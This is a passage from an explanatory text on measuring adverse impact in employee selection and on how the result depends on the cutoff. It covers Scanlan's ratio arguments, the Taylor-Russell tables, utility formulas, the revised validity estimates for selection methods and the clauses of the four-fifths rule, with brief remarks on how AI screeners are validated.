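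Schield reports in *Statistical Literacy*, a review of Scanlan's work, that the public schools of St. Paul, Minnesota, narrowed the types of behaviour that led to suspension. Suspension rates then fell by 37% for Black students and 44% for white students, but the Black rate rose from 6.2 times the white rate to 7.6 times. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since cuts of that size would have raised the ratio only to about 7.0, but the ratio rises either way. In percentage points, however, the Black rate fell about five times as much as the white rate, so the gap narrowed by that measure.

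Scanlan also reinterprets a hiring experiment by Devah Pager (2003), who sent out matched pairs of testers in which one tester reported a criminal conviction. Among white testers, 34% got a callback without a conviction and 17% with one. Among Black testers, the rates were 14% and 5%. The conviction cut callbacks by half for white testers and by nearly two-thirds for Black testers, which suggests that it harmed Black applicants more. But it raised the rate of *not* getting a callback by 26% for white testers and 10% for Black testers, which suggests the opposite. If the rates reflect underlying normal distributions, the conviction shifted the average by 0.54 standard deviations for white testers and 0.56 for Black testers, which is nearly the same.

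### Replies to Scanlan

In a 2005 monograph on measuring health disparities, the National Center for Health Statistics, a US federal agency, noted that the mammography gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white women narrowed or widened between 1990 and 1998, depending on whether one compared the rates of women who had been screened or of those who had not. The agency recommended always comparing the adverse outcome. Scanlan replied that both measures are flawed, so using one consistently does not solve the problem. He asked Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital to withdraw a measurement guide that ignored the problem, but their research integrity officers declined, calling the dispute a difference of scientific opinion.

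Other health researchers, including Lynch and Harper, argue that relative and absolute differences can both be valid and that choosing between them involves a value judgement. Scanlan answers that there is only one fact about how strongly some force is separating the groups. He is right if the question is which of his four employers has the most unequal scores. But an applicant or a regulator may also want to know how many people missed out on a job, which does change with the cutoff.

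Lambert and Subramanian (2012), in *Disparities in Socio-Economic Outcomes*, derive the rule for cases in which one group is disadvantaged in a precise statistical sense. Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017), in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, prove that both ratios move as Scanlan describes whenever the *likelihood ratio* (the height of the disadvantaged group's score curve divided by the height of the advantaged group's) never increases as scores rise. Two normal, logistic, or exponential curves that differ only by a shift meet this condition, but shifted copies of some heavy-tailed curves, such as the Pareto and the lognormal, do not.

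They also prove that, where the rule holds, a looser cutoff raises both the disadvantaged group's share of passes and its share of failures. In the running example, with groups of equal size, lowering the cutoff from 55 to 42.2 raises group B's share of passes from 38% to 47% and its share of failures from 58% to 68%.

For normal curves, the rule holds at every cutoff only if the spreads are equal. Thomas and Hettmansperger give an example in which the advantaged group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the disadvantaged group has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1. At a cutoff of 1.5, 15.9% of each group passes, so there is no gap on any measure. At a cutoff of 0.5, 50% of the advantaged group and 46.4% of the disadvantaged group pass. The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.93 and the failure ratio rises from 1 to 1.07, so lowering the cutoff makes both measures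 worse. Scanlan describes the rule as a tendency and regards departures from it as the main thing worth investigating. To recognise a departure, an auditor needs the score distributions, or at least the results at several cutoffs.

### Trends that depend on the cut score

American schools ran into the same problem under the No Child Left Behind Act, which made the percentage of "proficient" students, those who scored at or above a cut score on a test, the main measure of achievement. Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with "proficiency"* that such percentages give a limited and unrepresentative picture of score trends and of gaps between groups.

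Suppose groups A and B in the running example are now pupils, and every pupil gains five points over some years. Their averages rise from 55 and 50 to 60 and 55, and the score gap stays at 0.5.

| Cut score | Difference before | Difference after | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.1 points | 15.0 points | Narrowing |
| 55 | 19.1 points | 19.1 points | No change |
| 65 | 9.2 points | 15.0 points | Widening |

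Even if pupils in two states improved identically, the state with an easy test could report a narrower gap in pass rates between groups while the state with a hard test reported a wider one. An employer who compares this year's pass rates with last year's could be misled in the same way whenever the quality of the applicant pool changes, even if the model and cutoff stay the same.

Ho also objected to the incentives, since a school gains by raising pupils from just below the cut score to just above it and gains nothing from helping anyone else. A developer who tests a hiring model at one cutoff has a similar incentive. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, warn that someone could pick the cutoff that equalises selection rates even though the ranking strongly favours one group.

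### Who bears the harm

Comparing pass rates makes most sense when passing is a scarce benefit. If a company hires 2% of applicants, rejection is normal, and what matters to an applicant is her chance of being hired. When failure is rare, as with school suspensions or rejections by a basic eligibility check, it makes most sense to compare failure rates. At the lenient cutoff in the running example, group B fails more than twice as often as group A (22% versus 10%), but the impact ratio of 0.87 makes the gap look small.

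The percentage-point difference shows how many people in each hundred are affected, and it is the same size whether it compares pass rates or failure rates. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer who hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The impact ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the first employer falls below the four-fifths threshold. But for every 1,000 Black applicants, matching the white rate would mean 5 more hires at the first employer and 170 more at the second. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first is the more serious threat to equal opportunity. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the hiring rates imply score gaps of 0.12 and 0.67 standard deviations, which supports their doubt.

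Schield suggests returning to percentage points if ratios cause this much confusion. But that would make very selective employers look nearly blameless, because their percentage-point differences are always small. Swapping passes for failures only inverts the odds ratio, which is an advantage, and analysts often get one from logistic regression when they adjust for qualifications. It is harder to interpret, though. An odds ratio of 2.5 at the lenient cutoff does not mean that group A passes 2.5 times as often, since the pass rates there are 90% and 78%.

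American employment law settled on comparing pass rates in the 1970s. Raghavan and Kim trace the choice to the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines*, in which four federal agencies agreed on when an employer would have to justify a test. The agencies wanted a practical way to find serious discrepancies in hiring and promotion, so they compared the rates at which groups were hired and promoted. Courts likewise ask whether a practice denies equal access to employment opportunities, and applicants gain that access by passing.

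Pass rates are also preferable in hiring for an arithmetical reason. A failure-based version of the four-fifths rule might flag a failure ratio above 1.25. But if 20% or less of group A passes, at least 80% of it fails, so the failure ratio cannot exceed 1.25 even when the employer rejects everyone in group B. Conversely, the pass-based rule can never flag a procedure that passes at least 80% of the group with the lower pass rate.

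That blind spot matters in layoffs. A blog post by IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, describes a hypothetical company that lays off its staff and then rehires 90% of the younger employees and 80% of the older ones. Comparing the rehire rates gives a ratio of 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Comparing the shares who stay laid off, 10% of the younger and 20% of the older, gives 0.50, which fails it. The same problem arises when an automated screen removes a small share of applicants, because the employer can compare either pass rates or rejection rates.

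### Measures that need no cutoff

An auditor who has the scores can avoid choosing a cutoff by comparing the groups' whole distributions. The simplest measure is the score gap, *d*, which is 0.5 throughout the table that opened this section. Scanlan proposes estimating *d* from pass rates when the scores are unavailable. If scores are normally distributed, each pass rate corresponds to a distance between the group's average and the cutoff, and the difference between the two distances is *d*. In *Regulators Need Schooling on Measuring Lending Bias*, an American Banker article, he calculates that approval rates of 70% and 60% imply a gap of 0.27, and rates of 98% and 95% a gap of 0.41.

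Scanlan acknowledges that this relies on an assumption that outsiders usually cannot check. The assumption fails in the earlier example, where group B's scores are more spread out than group A's, so the estimated gap still depends on the cutoff. It is 0.38 at a cutoff of 45, 0.15 at 55 and −0.08 at 65. Calculating *d* directly from the scores avoids this dependence, but a single average gap hides the reversal at high scores.

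The value of *d* also cannot show why the groups differ. In a 2017 post for the Federalist Society, Scanlan estimated gaps between Black and white students of 0.38 for getting into fights and 0.40 for being injured in one, and a gap of 0.39 between Black and white youths for simple assault arrests. He considers the arrest figure about what one would expect without discrimination. The method is too weak to support that inference. Only 0.9% of Black youths and 0.3% of white youths were arrested, so the estimate depends on the shape of the extreme tails, where nobody has checked the normal assumption. Similar estimates for different events could also conceal biases that offset other differences.

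A second measure is the probability that a randomly chosen member of group A outscores a randomly chosen member of group B, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 when the two groups have the same score distribution. If both distributions are normal with equal spreads, it is Φ(*d*/√2), which is 0.64 in the running example.

The probability depends only on the order of the scores. If a vendor replaces every score with its logarithm, *d* may change, but the probability stays the same because the ranking does not change. *Metric-free measures of test score trends and gaps with policy-relevant examples* (Ho and Haertel, 2006) recommends measures with this property when there is no good reason to think a point represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. The paper uses such measures to compare gaps between Hispanic and white pupils across four Californian testing programmes with different scales.

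Two groups can have different pass rates even when a random member of one has a 0.5 probability of outscoring a random member of the other. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 55, but the standard deviation is 10 in one group and 13 in the other. The probability is then 0.5, yet at a cutoff of 70, 6.7% of the first group and 12.4% of the second pass, an impact ratio of 0.54.

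Distances between distributions can detect a difference like that. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest difference in pass rates at any cutoff, 19.7 percentage points in the running example. The *Wasserstein distance* adds up the differences across all cutoffs, which gives the area between the two groups' pass-rate curves. When the groups differ only by a shift, it equals the difference between their averages, here 5 points on the score scale. Both distances are zero only when the distributions are identical, which is also what parity at every cutoff requires.

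These measures suit systems that do more than pass or reject people. Raghavan and Kim note that some employers interview people in rank order until they make an offer, and that a ranking can influence later decisions even after a screen has passed a parity test. In those cases, a gap among scores well above the cutoff can still keep people from being hired.

When the employer does apply a single cutoff, however, measures that cover the whole score range also count differences that don't affect who passes. Suppose a vendor adds 10 points to the score of every group B applicant who scored below 40. The score gap falls from 0.50 to about 0.38, and the probability and the Wasserstein distance also move towards equality. At a cutoff of 55, all of those applicants still fail, so the impact ratio stays at 0.62.

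## What a stricter cutoff gains the employer: the Taylor-Russell tables

An employer whose impact ratio is too low can usually raise it by lowering the cutoff. Many employers resist, partly because their interview capacity is limited and partly because, if the scores predict job performance, a lower cutoff lets in more people who will do the job badly. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939), written at the Western Electric Company, introduced the standard method for estimating that effect.

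Their calculation uses the scores' *validity*, the correlation between screening scores and later job performance. A validity of 0 means that the scores carry no information, and 1 means that they rank people perfectly. Psychologists at the time judged a test by an "efficiency" index, 1 − √(1 − validity²), which is only 13% for a validity of 0.5. Taylor and Russell thought this far too pessimistic, because an employer only needs to pick good people from the top of the list, not predict everybody's performance. The higher the employer can set the cutoff, the more useful a mediocre test becomes.

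### The four outcomes

The calculation uses the validity, the selection ratio, and the *base rate*, which is the share of all applicants who would perform satisfactorily if hired. Taylor and Russell estimated the base rate from the share of satisfactory workers among existing staff. The output is the *success ratio*, the share of those selected who perform satisfactorily. For simplicity, we assume that everyone who passes the cutoff is hired.

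Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them would succeed in the job, and the test has a validity of 0.5. Each applicant falls into one of four groups, depending on whether they pass the cutoff and whether they would succeed.

| | Half pass | A tenth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and succeeds | 333 | 84 |
| Hired and fails | 167 | 16 |
| Rejected though able | 167 | 416 |
| Rejected and unable | 333 | 484 |
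| Success ratio | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Hiring at random would give a success ratio of 0.50, so the test yields 17 more good hires per hundred at the looser cutoff and 34 more at the stricter one.

The figures assume that scores and performance follow normal curves and that average performance rises in a straight line with the score. Let *x* be an applicant's score and *y* the lowest satisfactory performance, both in standard deviations above the average, and let *r* be the validity. The applicant's chance of succeeding is then

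Φ((*r·x* − *y*) / √(1 − *r*²)).

With a validity of 0.5 and the success line at average performance, an applicant with an average score has a 50% chance. One standard deviation above the average the chance is 72%, and two above it is 88%. The success ratio averages these chances over everyone at or above the cutoff, which is why it climbs as the cutoff rises. Written as a single expression, it is

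success ratio = P(score above cutoff and performance satisfactory) / P(score above cutoff).

When both lines sit at the average, the numerator is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/(2π). For a validity of 0.5, that comes to 1/3, and dividing by 1/2, the share who pass, gives 2/3. Other combinations need numerical integration, so Taylor and Russell printed the results in eleven tables, one per base rate. A few entries from the table for a base rate of 50% show the pattern.

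| Validity | 10% selected | 30% selected | 50% selected | 70% selected | 90% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Even a good test gains an employer almost nothing if the employer hires nearly every applicant, but a poor test helps a fair amount if the employer hires only a tenth of them. Taylor and Russell point out that a test with a validity of 0.5 is more useful to an employer who selects 20% of applicants than a perfect test is to one who selects 65%. In the first case 78% of those hired succeed, compared with 77% in the second.

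The stricter cutoff also turns away far more able people, 416 against 167. With 100 places and 500 able applicants, even a perfect test would turn away 400 able people, so this test's mistakes add only 16. The mistakes have a much larger effect on which able people are turned away.

### The trade-off with the impact ratio

Raising the cutoff improves the success ratio but lowers the impact ratio. In the running example, where the groups' average scores are half a standard deviation apart, the impact ratio falls from 0.62 to 0.37 when the share of group A that passes drops from 50% to 10%. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the success ratios of 0.67 and 0.84, because Taylor and Russell's selection ratio is the share of the whole applicant pool that passes. If the two groups are equal in size, the impact ratio is 0.67 when half of the whole pool passes and 0.41 when a tenth passes.

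| | 50% pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|
| Success ratio (share of the whole pool) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Impact ratio (share of the whole pool) | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Impact ratio (share of group A) | 0.62 | 0.37 |

To satisfy the four-fifths rule, the employer would have to lower the cutoff to 46, which passes about 74% of the pool. At a base rate of 50%, that cuts the success ratio to about 0.59, not much better than the 0.50 expected from random selection. As long as the score gap and the validity stay the same, a higher cutoff would produce better hires but push the impact ratio below 0.80.

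The gain from a test has to be measured against whatever screening the employer would otherwise use, which is seldom random selection. Autor and Scarborough (2005), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a test. Workers hired under the test stayed about 10% longer, and the stores fired slightly fewer of them for cause. Minority applicants scored significantly worse on the test, yet the switch had no measurable effect on minority hiring. The informal screening may already have disadvantaged minority applicants about as much as the test did. An impact ratio calculated from the test alone would not account for the effect of that earlier screening.

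### Able applicants in each group

Taylor and Russell treated applicants as one pool. Splitting the pool requires an assumption about how scores relate to performance in each group. The usual one is that the same regression line fits both groups. The line gives the average performance of people with a given score, so members of groups A and B who score 60 would do the job equally well on average. Psychologists call a test with this property unbiased.

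If the same regression line predicts performance for both groups and the validity is 0.5, each standard deviation of score corresponds to half a standard deviation of performance. The performance gap between the groups is therefore smaller than the score gap. It equals the validity times the score gap, *d*, so a *d* of 0.5 gives a performance gap of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 standard deviations. If success means performing at or above group A's average, half of group A and 40.1% of group B would succeed. For 10,000 applicants in each group, the four outcomes are as follows.

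| | A, cutoff 55 | B, cutoff 55 | A, cutoff 67.8 | B, cutoff 67.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired and succeeds | 3,333 | 1,966 | 838 | 310 |
| Hired and fails | 1,667 | 1,119 | 162 | 64 |
| Rejected though able | 1,667 | 2,047 | 4,162 | 3,703 |
| Rejected and unable | 3,333 | 4,868 | 4,838 | 5,923 |
| Share of hires who succeed | 67% | 64% | 84% | 83% |
| Share of able applicants who pass | 67% | 49% | 17% | 8% |

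The employer sees little difference between the groups, because hires from group B succeed nearly as often as hires from group A, and the gap almost disappears at the stricter cutoff. But able applicants from group B are less likely to pass the screen. At a cutoff of 55, two-thirds of the able members of group A pass, compared with half of the able members of group B. At 67.8, an able member of group A is more than twice as likely to pass as an able member of group B.

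The performance gap does not justify a difference that large. If the test measured performance perfectly, the gap in scores would equal the gap in performance, 0.25. Passing half of group A would then give an impact ratio of 0.80 instead of the actual 0.62, and passing a tenth would give 0.63 instead of 0.37.

The reason is that a test with a validity of 0.5 picks up much besides performance. Take one person from each group who would perform identically, 0.8 standard deviations above group A's average. The member of group A scores 59 on average. The member of group B scores 55.25 on average, because imperfect scores fall back towards the average of the group, and group B's average is lower. In symbols, the score gap between equally good workers is

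*d* − validity × (validity × *d*) = *d*(1 − validity²),

or 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 standard deviations here. At a cutoff of 55, about 68% of such members of group A pass, against 51% of such members of group B. Only a perfect test, or one with no score gap to begin with, closes this difference.

Theron (2009) points out in *The diversity–validity dilemma* that even a perfect test produces adverse impact under strict top-down selection if the groups' average performance differs. The ratios of 0.80 and 0.63 are examples. He also says that selection instruments cannot be judged by how much adverse impact they cause, which seems too strong. If the performance gap is fixed at 0.25 and one regression line serves both groups, a test with a validity of 0.3 must have a score gap of 0.83, and its impact ratio is 0.40 when half of group A passes. At a validity of 0.5, the ratio is 0.62. So of two unbiased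 tests for the same job, the more valid one has less adverse impact. The familiar conflict between validity and adverse impact comes from comparing tests that measure different things.

### The carpenters

After the Justice Department challenged the US Employment Service's within-group percentile scores, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the practice and based a policy on this arithmetic. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the committee's 1989 report, uses data on 91 white and 45 Black carpenters to illustrate the problem. The carpenters took the test while employed, and their supervisors rated their work. The committee set arbitrary cutoffs for both the test scores and the ratings.

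| | White, fails test | White, passes test | Black, fails test | Black, passes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at the job | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor at the job | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

The test failed 15% of the good white carpenters (11 of 71) and 50% of the good Black carpenters (8 of 16). But among those who passed, 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black carpenters were poor at the job, so by this measure the test overrated Black candidates, if anything. The committee held that both comparisons were correct and that the first mattered more, because the damage from an imperfect test should not fall mainly on groups that discrimination had already harmed. It also insisted that race was not the mechanism. Low scorers of every race face the same risk of wrongful rejection, but the groups differ in how many low scorers they have. The 50% is a loose estimate because the table includes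 only 16 good Black carpenters, and the argument rests more on the general arithmetic than on this sample.

Linda Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), attacked both the reasoning and the remedy. She argued that splitting performance into good and poor treats a barely acceptable worker and an outstanding one as equals, and that good white workers outperform good Black workers on average. The running example shows a similar gap. Members of group A above the success line perform 0.80 standard deviations above group A's average, while members of group B above the line perform 0.71 above that same average. But this gap explains very little of the difference in pass rates, which were still 68% and 51% when the two people compared had identical performance.

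Her point that the measured unfairness depends on where the lines fall is stronger. In the running example, able members of group B pass 73% as often as able members of group A at one cutoff and 46% as often at the other. Gottfredson also noted that the favoured remedy of raising every minority score, which was banned in 1991, would mostly help minority applicants who already scored well, because employers select from the top. People the test had wrongly rejected would often still miss out.

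### When one line does not fit both groups

All this assumes an unbiased test. Aguinis and Smith (2007), in *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*, examine what happens when the employer wrongly believes that one regression line fits both groups. They separate the errors Taylor and Russell counted, which come from imperfect prediction, from errors caused by treating a biased test as unbiased, and they calculate the second kind.

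Their example uses an unbiased ability test with a validity of 0.5. The majority group averages 100 and the minority group 92.8, with a standard deviation of 10, and supervisors rate performance from 1 to 5. An employer who wants people with an expected rating of at least 3.25 needs a cutoff of 102.8, which 39.0% of the majority and 15.9% of the minority pass, an impact ratio of 0.41. Raising the ratio to 0.80 requires lowering the minimum expected rating to 2.45 and the cutoff to 86.8, which 90.7% of the majority and 72.6% of the minority pass. An employer with only a few vacancies would still have to choose among most of the applicants.

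Next they make the test biased by raising the majority group's average performance and changing nothing else, so that the majority outperforms the minority by 0.39 rating points at any given score. An employer who overlooks this and wants a rating of 3 sets the cutoff at 92.07. At that cutoff, 22% of all minority applicants pass although their own group's line predicts a rating below 3, and 5.5% of all majority applicants fail although theirs predicts at least 3. The impact ratio is 0.67, so an auditor would report adverse impact against the minority group even though the test is biased in that group's favour.

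In the last scenario the minority group's scores are also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 15. Because of the unequal spreads, as explained earlier, the impact ratio first falls and then recovers as the employer's standard rises. It is below 0.80 only when the employer wants an expected rating between 2.53 and 3.91. At 3.91, 12.2% of the minority group and 15.3% of the majority group pass, which just meets the four-fifths rule. But the minority group's own regression line predicts performance below the standard for most of the minority applicants who pass (11.2 of the 12.2 percentage points). A badly biased test can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule, and an unbiased test can just as easily fail it.

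Employers may not know which situation they are in. Aguinis and Smith note that the usual statistical check for differing regression lines often misses real differences unless the samples are very large. They also acknowledge that their calculations, like all the others in this section, rely on the performance ratings being fair. Most researchers think supervisors' ratings are free of racial bias, but a 2005 reanalysis that Aguinis and Smith cite found that Black workers' ratings, unlike white workers', depended on whether the supervisor was Black or white.

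### Counting performance in money

The success line is a weakness even when no groups are compared. With a validity of 0.5 and a tenth of applicants selected, Taylor and Russell's tables give a success ratio of 0.84 if half of the applicants count as satisfactory and 0.52 if a fifth do. The applicants, the test and the people hired are the same in both cases, so the test's apparent value changes only because the definition of success does. Moving a cutoff changes the apparent size of a group gap in the same way.

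The *Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula*, which three psychologists developed between the 1940s and 1960s, avoids the line by valuing performance on a continuous scale:

gain = *N* × *T* × *r* × SD*y* × φ(*z*)/SR − cost.

*N* is the number of people hired, *T* the years they stay, *r* the validity, and SD*y* the standard deviation of performance in money, roughly the yearly difference in value between an average worker and a good one. SR is the selection ratio, *z* is the cutoff in standard deviations above the average score, and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at that cutoff. The people selected score on average φ(*z*)/SR standard deviations above the pool's average, which is 0.80 when half pass and 1.75 when a tenth pass.

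Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put SD*y* at 40% or more of the average salary for the job. At 40%, SD*y* for a $50,000 job is $20,000, so with a validity of 0.5 each hire is worth about $8,000 more a year than a random hire if the employer takes the top half of applicants, and about $17,500 more if it takes the top tenth. Because the formula has no success line, it can also be used to calculate the performance gap between the groups once hired, which is small. In the running example, hires from group A outperform hires from group B by 0.08 standard deviations at a cutoff of 55 and by 0.04 at 67.8.

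The gain per hire keeps growing as the cutoff rises, but an employer with a fixed number of vacancies needs more applicants to use a stricter cutoff. Filling 100 jobs from the top half takes 200 applicants, and filling them from the top tenth takes 1,000. Because software can score each extra applicant at almost no cost, there is reason to expect stricter cutoffs, and lower impact ratios, as automated screening spreads.

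The formula has its own credibility problem. The manual for the software package *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection* (Gempp, 2026) gives an example with a validity of 0.35, a selection ratio of 20%, an SD*y* of 50,000, 100 hires who stay three years, and a cost of 75,000. The formula gives a net gain of about 7.3 million over random hiring, or 3.1 million over an existing method with a validity of 0.20. With the same inputs, the test would break even against random hiring at a validity of only 0.004. A calculation that makes practically any test profitable should raise doubts about its inputs, especially SD*y*. *Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes* (1995) acknowledges that such estimates have long had trouble gaining credibility and lists attempts to fix this, including better estimates of SD*y* and adjustments taken from corporate finance.

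Estimates of how hiring strategies compare are more reliable than estimates of the total dollar gain. Hunter and Hunter (1984) estimated that hiring by ability test for entry-level federal jobs was worth $15.61 billion a year. Hiring the top scorers within each group would lose 5% of that gain, and using a low cutoff would lose 83%. The dollar figure assumes a validity of 0.53, which now looks much too high. The percentages don't depend on validity, because it multiplies the gain from every strategy and cancels out in the ratios. The running example gives similar results. Taking the top tenth of each group loses about 3% of the gain from taking the top tenth of the whole pool, and passing 80% of applicants and then hiring at random among them loses about 80%. An employer who has to reduce adverse impact would therefore much rather adjust scores by group than lower the cutoff, but the law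 permits only lowering the cutoff.

### How valid are the tests?

For decades, personnel psychologists took their validity figures from Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, which put both ability tests and structured interviews at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that most such figures were too high by 0.10 to 0.20.

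The dispute is about *range restriction*. Researchers can only measure performance among people an employer has hired. If the employer hired people for their high scores, those scores span a narrower range than the applicants' did, which shrinks the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers correct it upwards. If an employer had hired the top half of applicants on the test under study, the right correction would be 67%. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers gave the test to existing staff whom the employer had chosen some other way, such as by interview. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the range is then only slightly narrower, usually calling for a correction of less than 10%, and say that earlier reviews applied the large correction to all the studies.

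*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side, along with the score gap between white and Black test-takers. The last two columns below are calculated from those gaps using the impact ratio formula.

| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Score gap (*d*) | Impact ratio, half of white applicants pass | Impact ratio, a tenth pass |
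|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Some of the gaps were measured among existing employees instead of applicants, so the ratios are rough. Even so, the ability test has gone from joint second to joint last in validity in this list, and it has the widest gap. Berry, Lievens and colleagues revisit the trade-off for this reason in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*. The conventional wisdom was that giving ability tests less weight would reduce adverse impact but also greatly reduce validity, and the inflated estimates exaggerated that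 loss.

Two 2023 papers dispute the revision. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that the new figures are mostly uncorrected ones, and *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends applying the correction to studies of existing staff and rejects the lower figure for ability tests. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it favours correction whenever the necessary information exists, but that studies of existing staff often don't report how the employer selected those employees.

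More recent data support the lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pools 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. Raising 0.22 by a further 67%, as if every employer had hired the top half on that same test, gives only 0.37. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, identify another source of inflation, the use of national score ranges instead of applicants' score ranges. Even SHL, which sells tests, says in its *Guidance for the interpretation of validity coefficients* that common practices can produce overestimates.

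The revision weakens the employer's case for a strict cutoff but doesn't remove it. With a base rate of 50% and 10% of applicants selected, the success ratio is 0.84 at a validity of 0.5, 0.71 at 0.3, and 0.64 at 0.2. Employers also rarely rely on one test. Across all combinations of five common methods, Sackett and colleagues found that the average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

The revision implies a greater disadvantage for applicants from the lower-scoring group. The score gap between equally good workers from the two groups is *d*(1 − validity²), where *d* is the overall gap. That is 74% of the overall gap at a validity of 0.51, 90% at 0.31, and 95% at 0.22. The National Academy committee had put the validity of the government's test at 0.30, and Gottfredson accused the committee of choosing methods that understated the figure and so exaggerated the unfairness. The revised estimate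 for ability tests is 0.31, close to the committee's figure.

### Validity evidence for AI screeners

An employer needs a validity figure for its AI screener to do any of these calculations, and evidence that the screener predicts performance is also central to defending its adverse impact in law. In 2023, AI screeners still lacked the kind of published evidence that exists for interviews and ability tests. Sackett and colleagues reported that readers kept asking how game-based assessments, automatically scored video interviews and similar tools compared with the older methods. The researchers could only answer that they hoped validity evidence would soon accumulate.

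Vendors often measure something other than validity. Pymetrics, as described earlier, trained its models to distinguish people already in a job from random profiles, not good workers from bad ones. Vendors of classifiers also tend to report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one. Gempp's manual cautions against assuming that AUC can always be converted to validity. Under the standard conversion, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of 0.43 if half of the cases are positive and 0.28 if a tenth are. If "positive" means that a recruiter liked the CV, neither correlation shows how well the classifier predicts job performance.

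A good impact ratio doesn't show that a screener selects better workers. A screener that assigned scores at random would have an expected impact ratio of 1 and a success ratio equal to the base rate at every cutoff. Raghavan and Kim (2026) warn that new problems arise when developers use selection-rate tests as a target while building a model, and recommend combining these tests with measures that use the extra information available at that stage.

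## The four-fifths rule, its critics and its legal standing

The *Uniform Guidelines* state the four-fifths rule in one sentence. Four more sentences in the same paragraph cover exceptions and missing evidence, but people who quote the rule usually leave them out. The EEOC (1978) and the other agencies wrote the paragraph to decide which employers to investigate, but it also determines which employers need a validation study. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, usually by showing with data that it relates to job performance. An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact does not need such a study.

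### The text, clause by clause

Federal enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard one above 0.80 that way. The Guidelines do not address a ratio of exactly 0.80. The ratio compares each group's pass rate with that of the group that passes most often, even if that group is a minority. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability, so the rule does not apply to the age claims against Workday.

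A difference that passes the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". For example, if an employer passes 60% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 50% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.83. But a gap that wide is very unlikely to arise by chance in groups that large, and 1,000 more people in the second group would have passed at the first group's rate.

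A smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. In the example of 200 applicants, 60 of 120 passed in group A and 24 of 80 in group B, a ratio of 0.60. If the employer had discouraged 20 members of group B who would have failed the screen, the same 24 would have passed out of 60, and the ratio would have been 0.80.

Conversely, a ratio below 0.80 may not indicate adverse impact if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. Suppose the employer persuades 40 more members of group B to apply, and 4 of them pass. Group B now has 28 successful applicants instead of 24, but the ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.47.

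The agencies also allow for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The women's selection rate is 0.67 times the men's, but if the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the men's rate would have been 0.67 times the women's.

When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period or from other places where employers used the procedure "in the same manner" in similar circumstances. The "same manner" would naturally include the same cutoff. A vendor's national figures at a cutoff of 0.5 would then be weak evidence about a client that interviews only the top tier.

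The agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer has kept no data on it and employs fewer members of a group in that kind of job than the labour market would suggest.

### Where the 80% came from

In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practice Commission convened a panel of testing specialists, whose work led to state guidelines in 1972 that included the 80% line. The figure did not come from a calculation. Dan Biddle, a personnel consultant who has written about the rule's history, reports that some members wanted 70% and others 90%. The federal agencies adopted the same line in their 1978 Guidelines.

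### What the law requires of a cutoff

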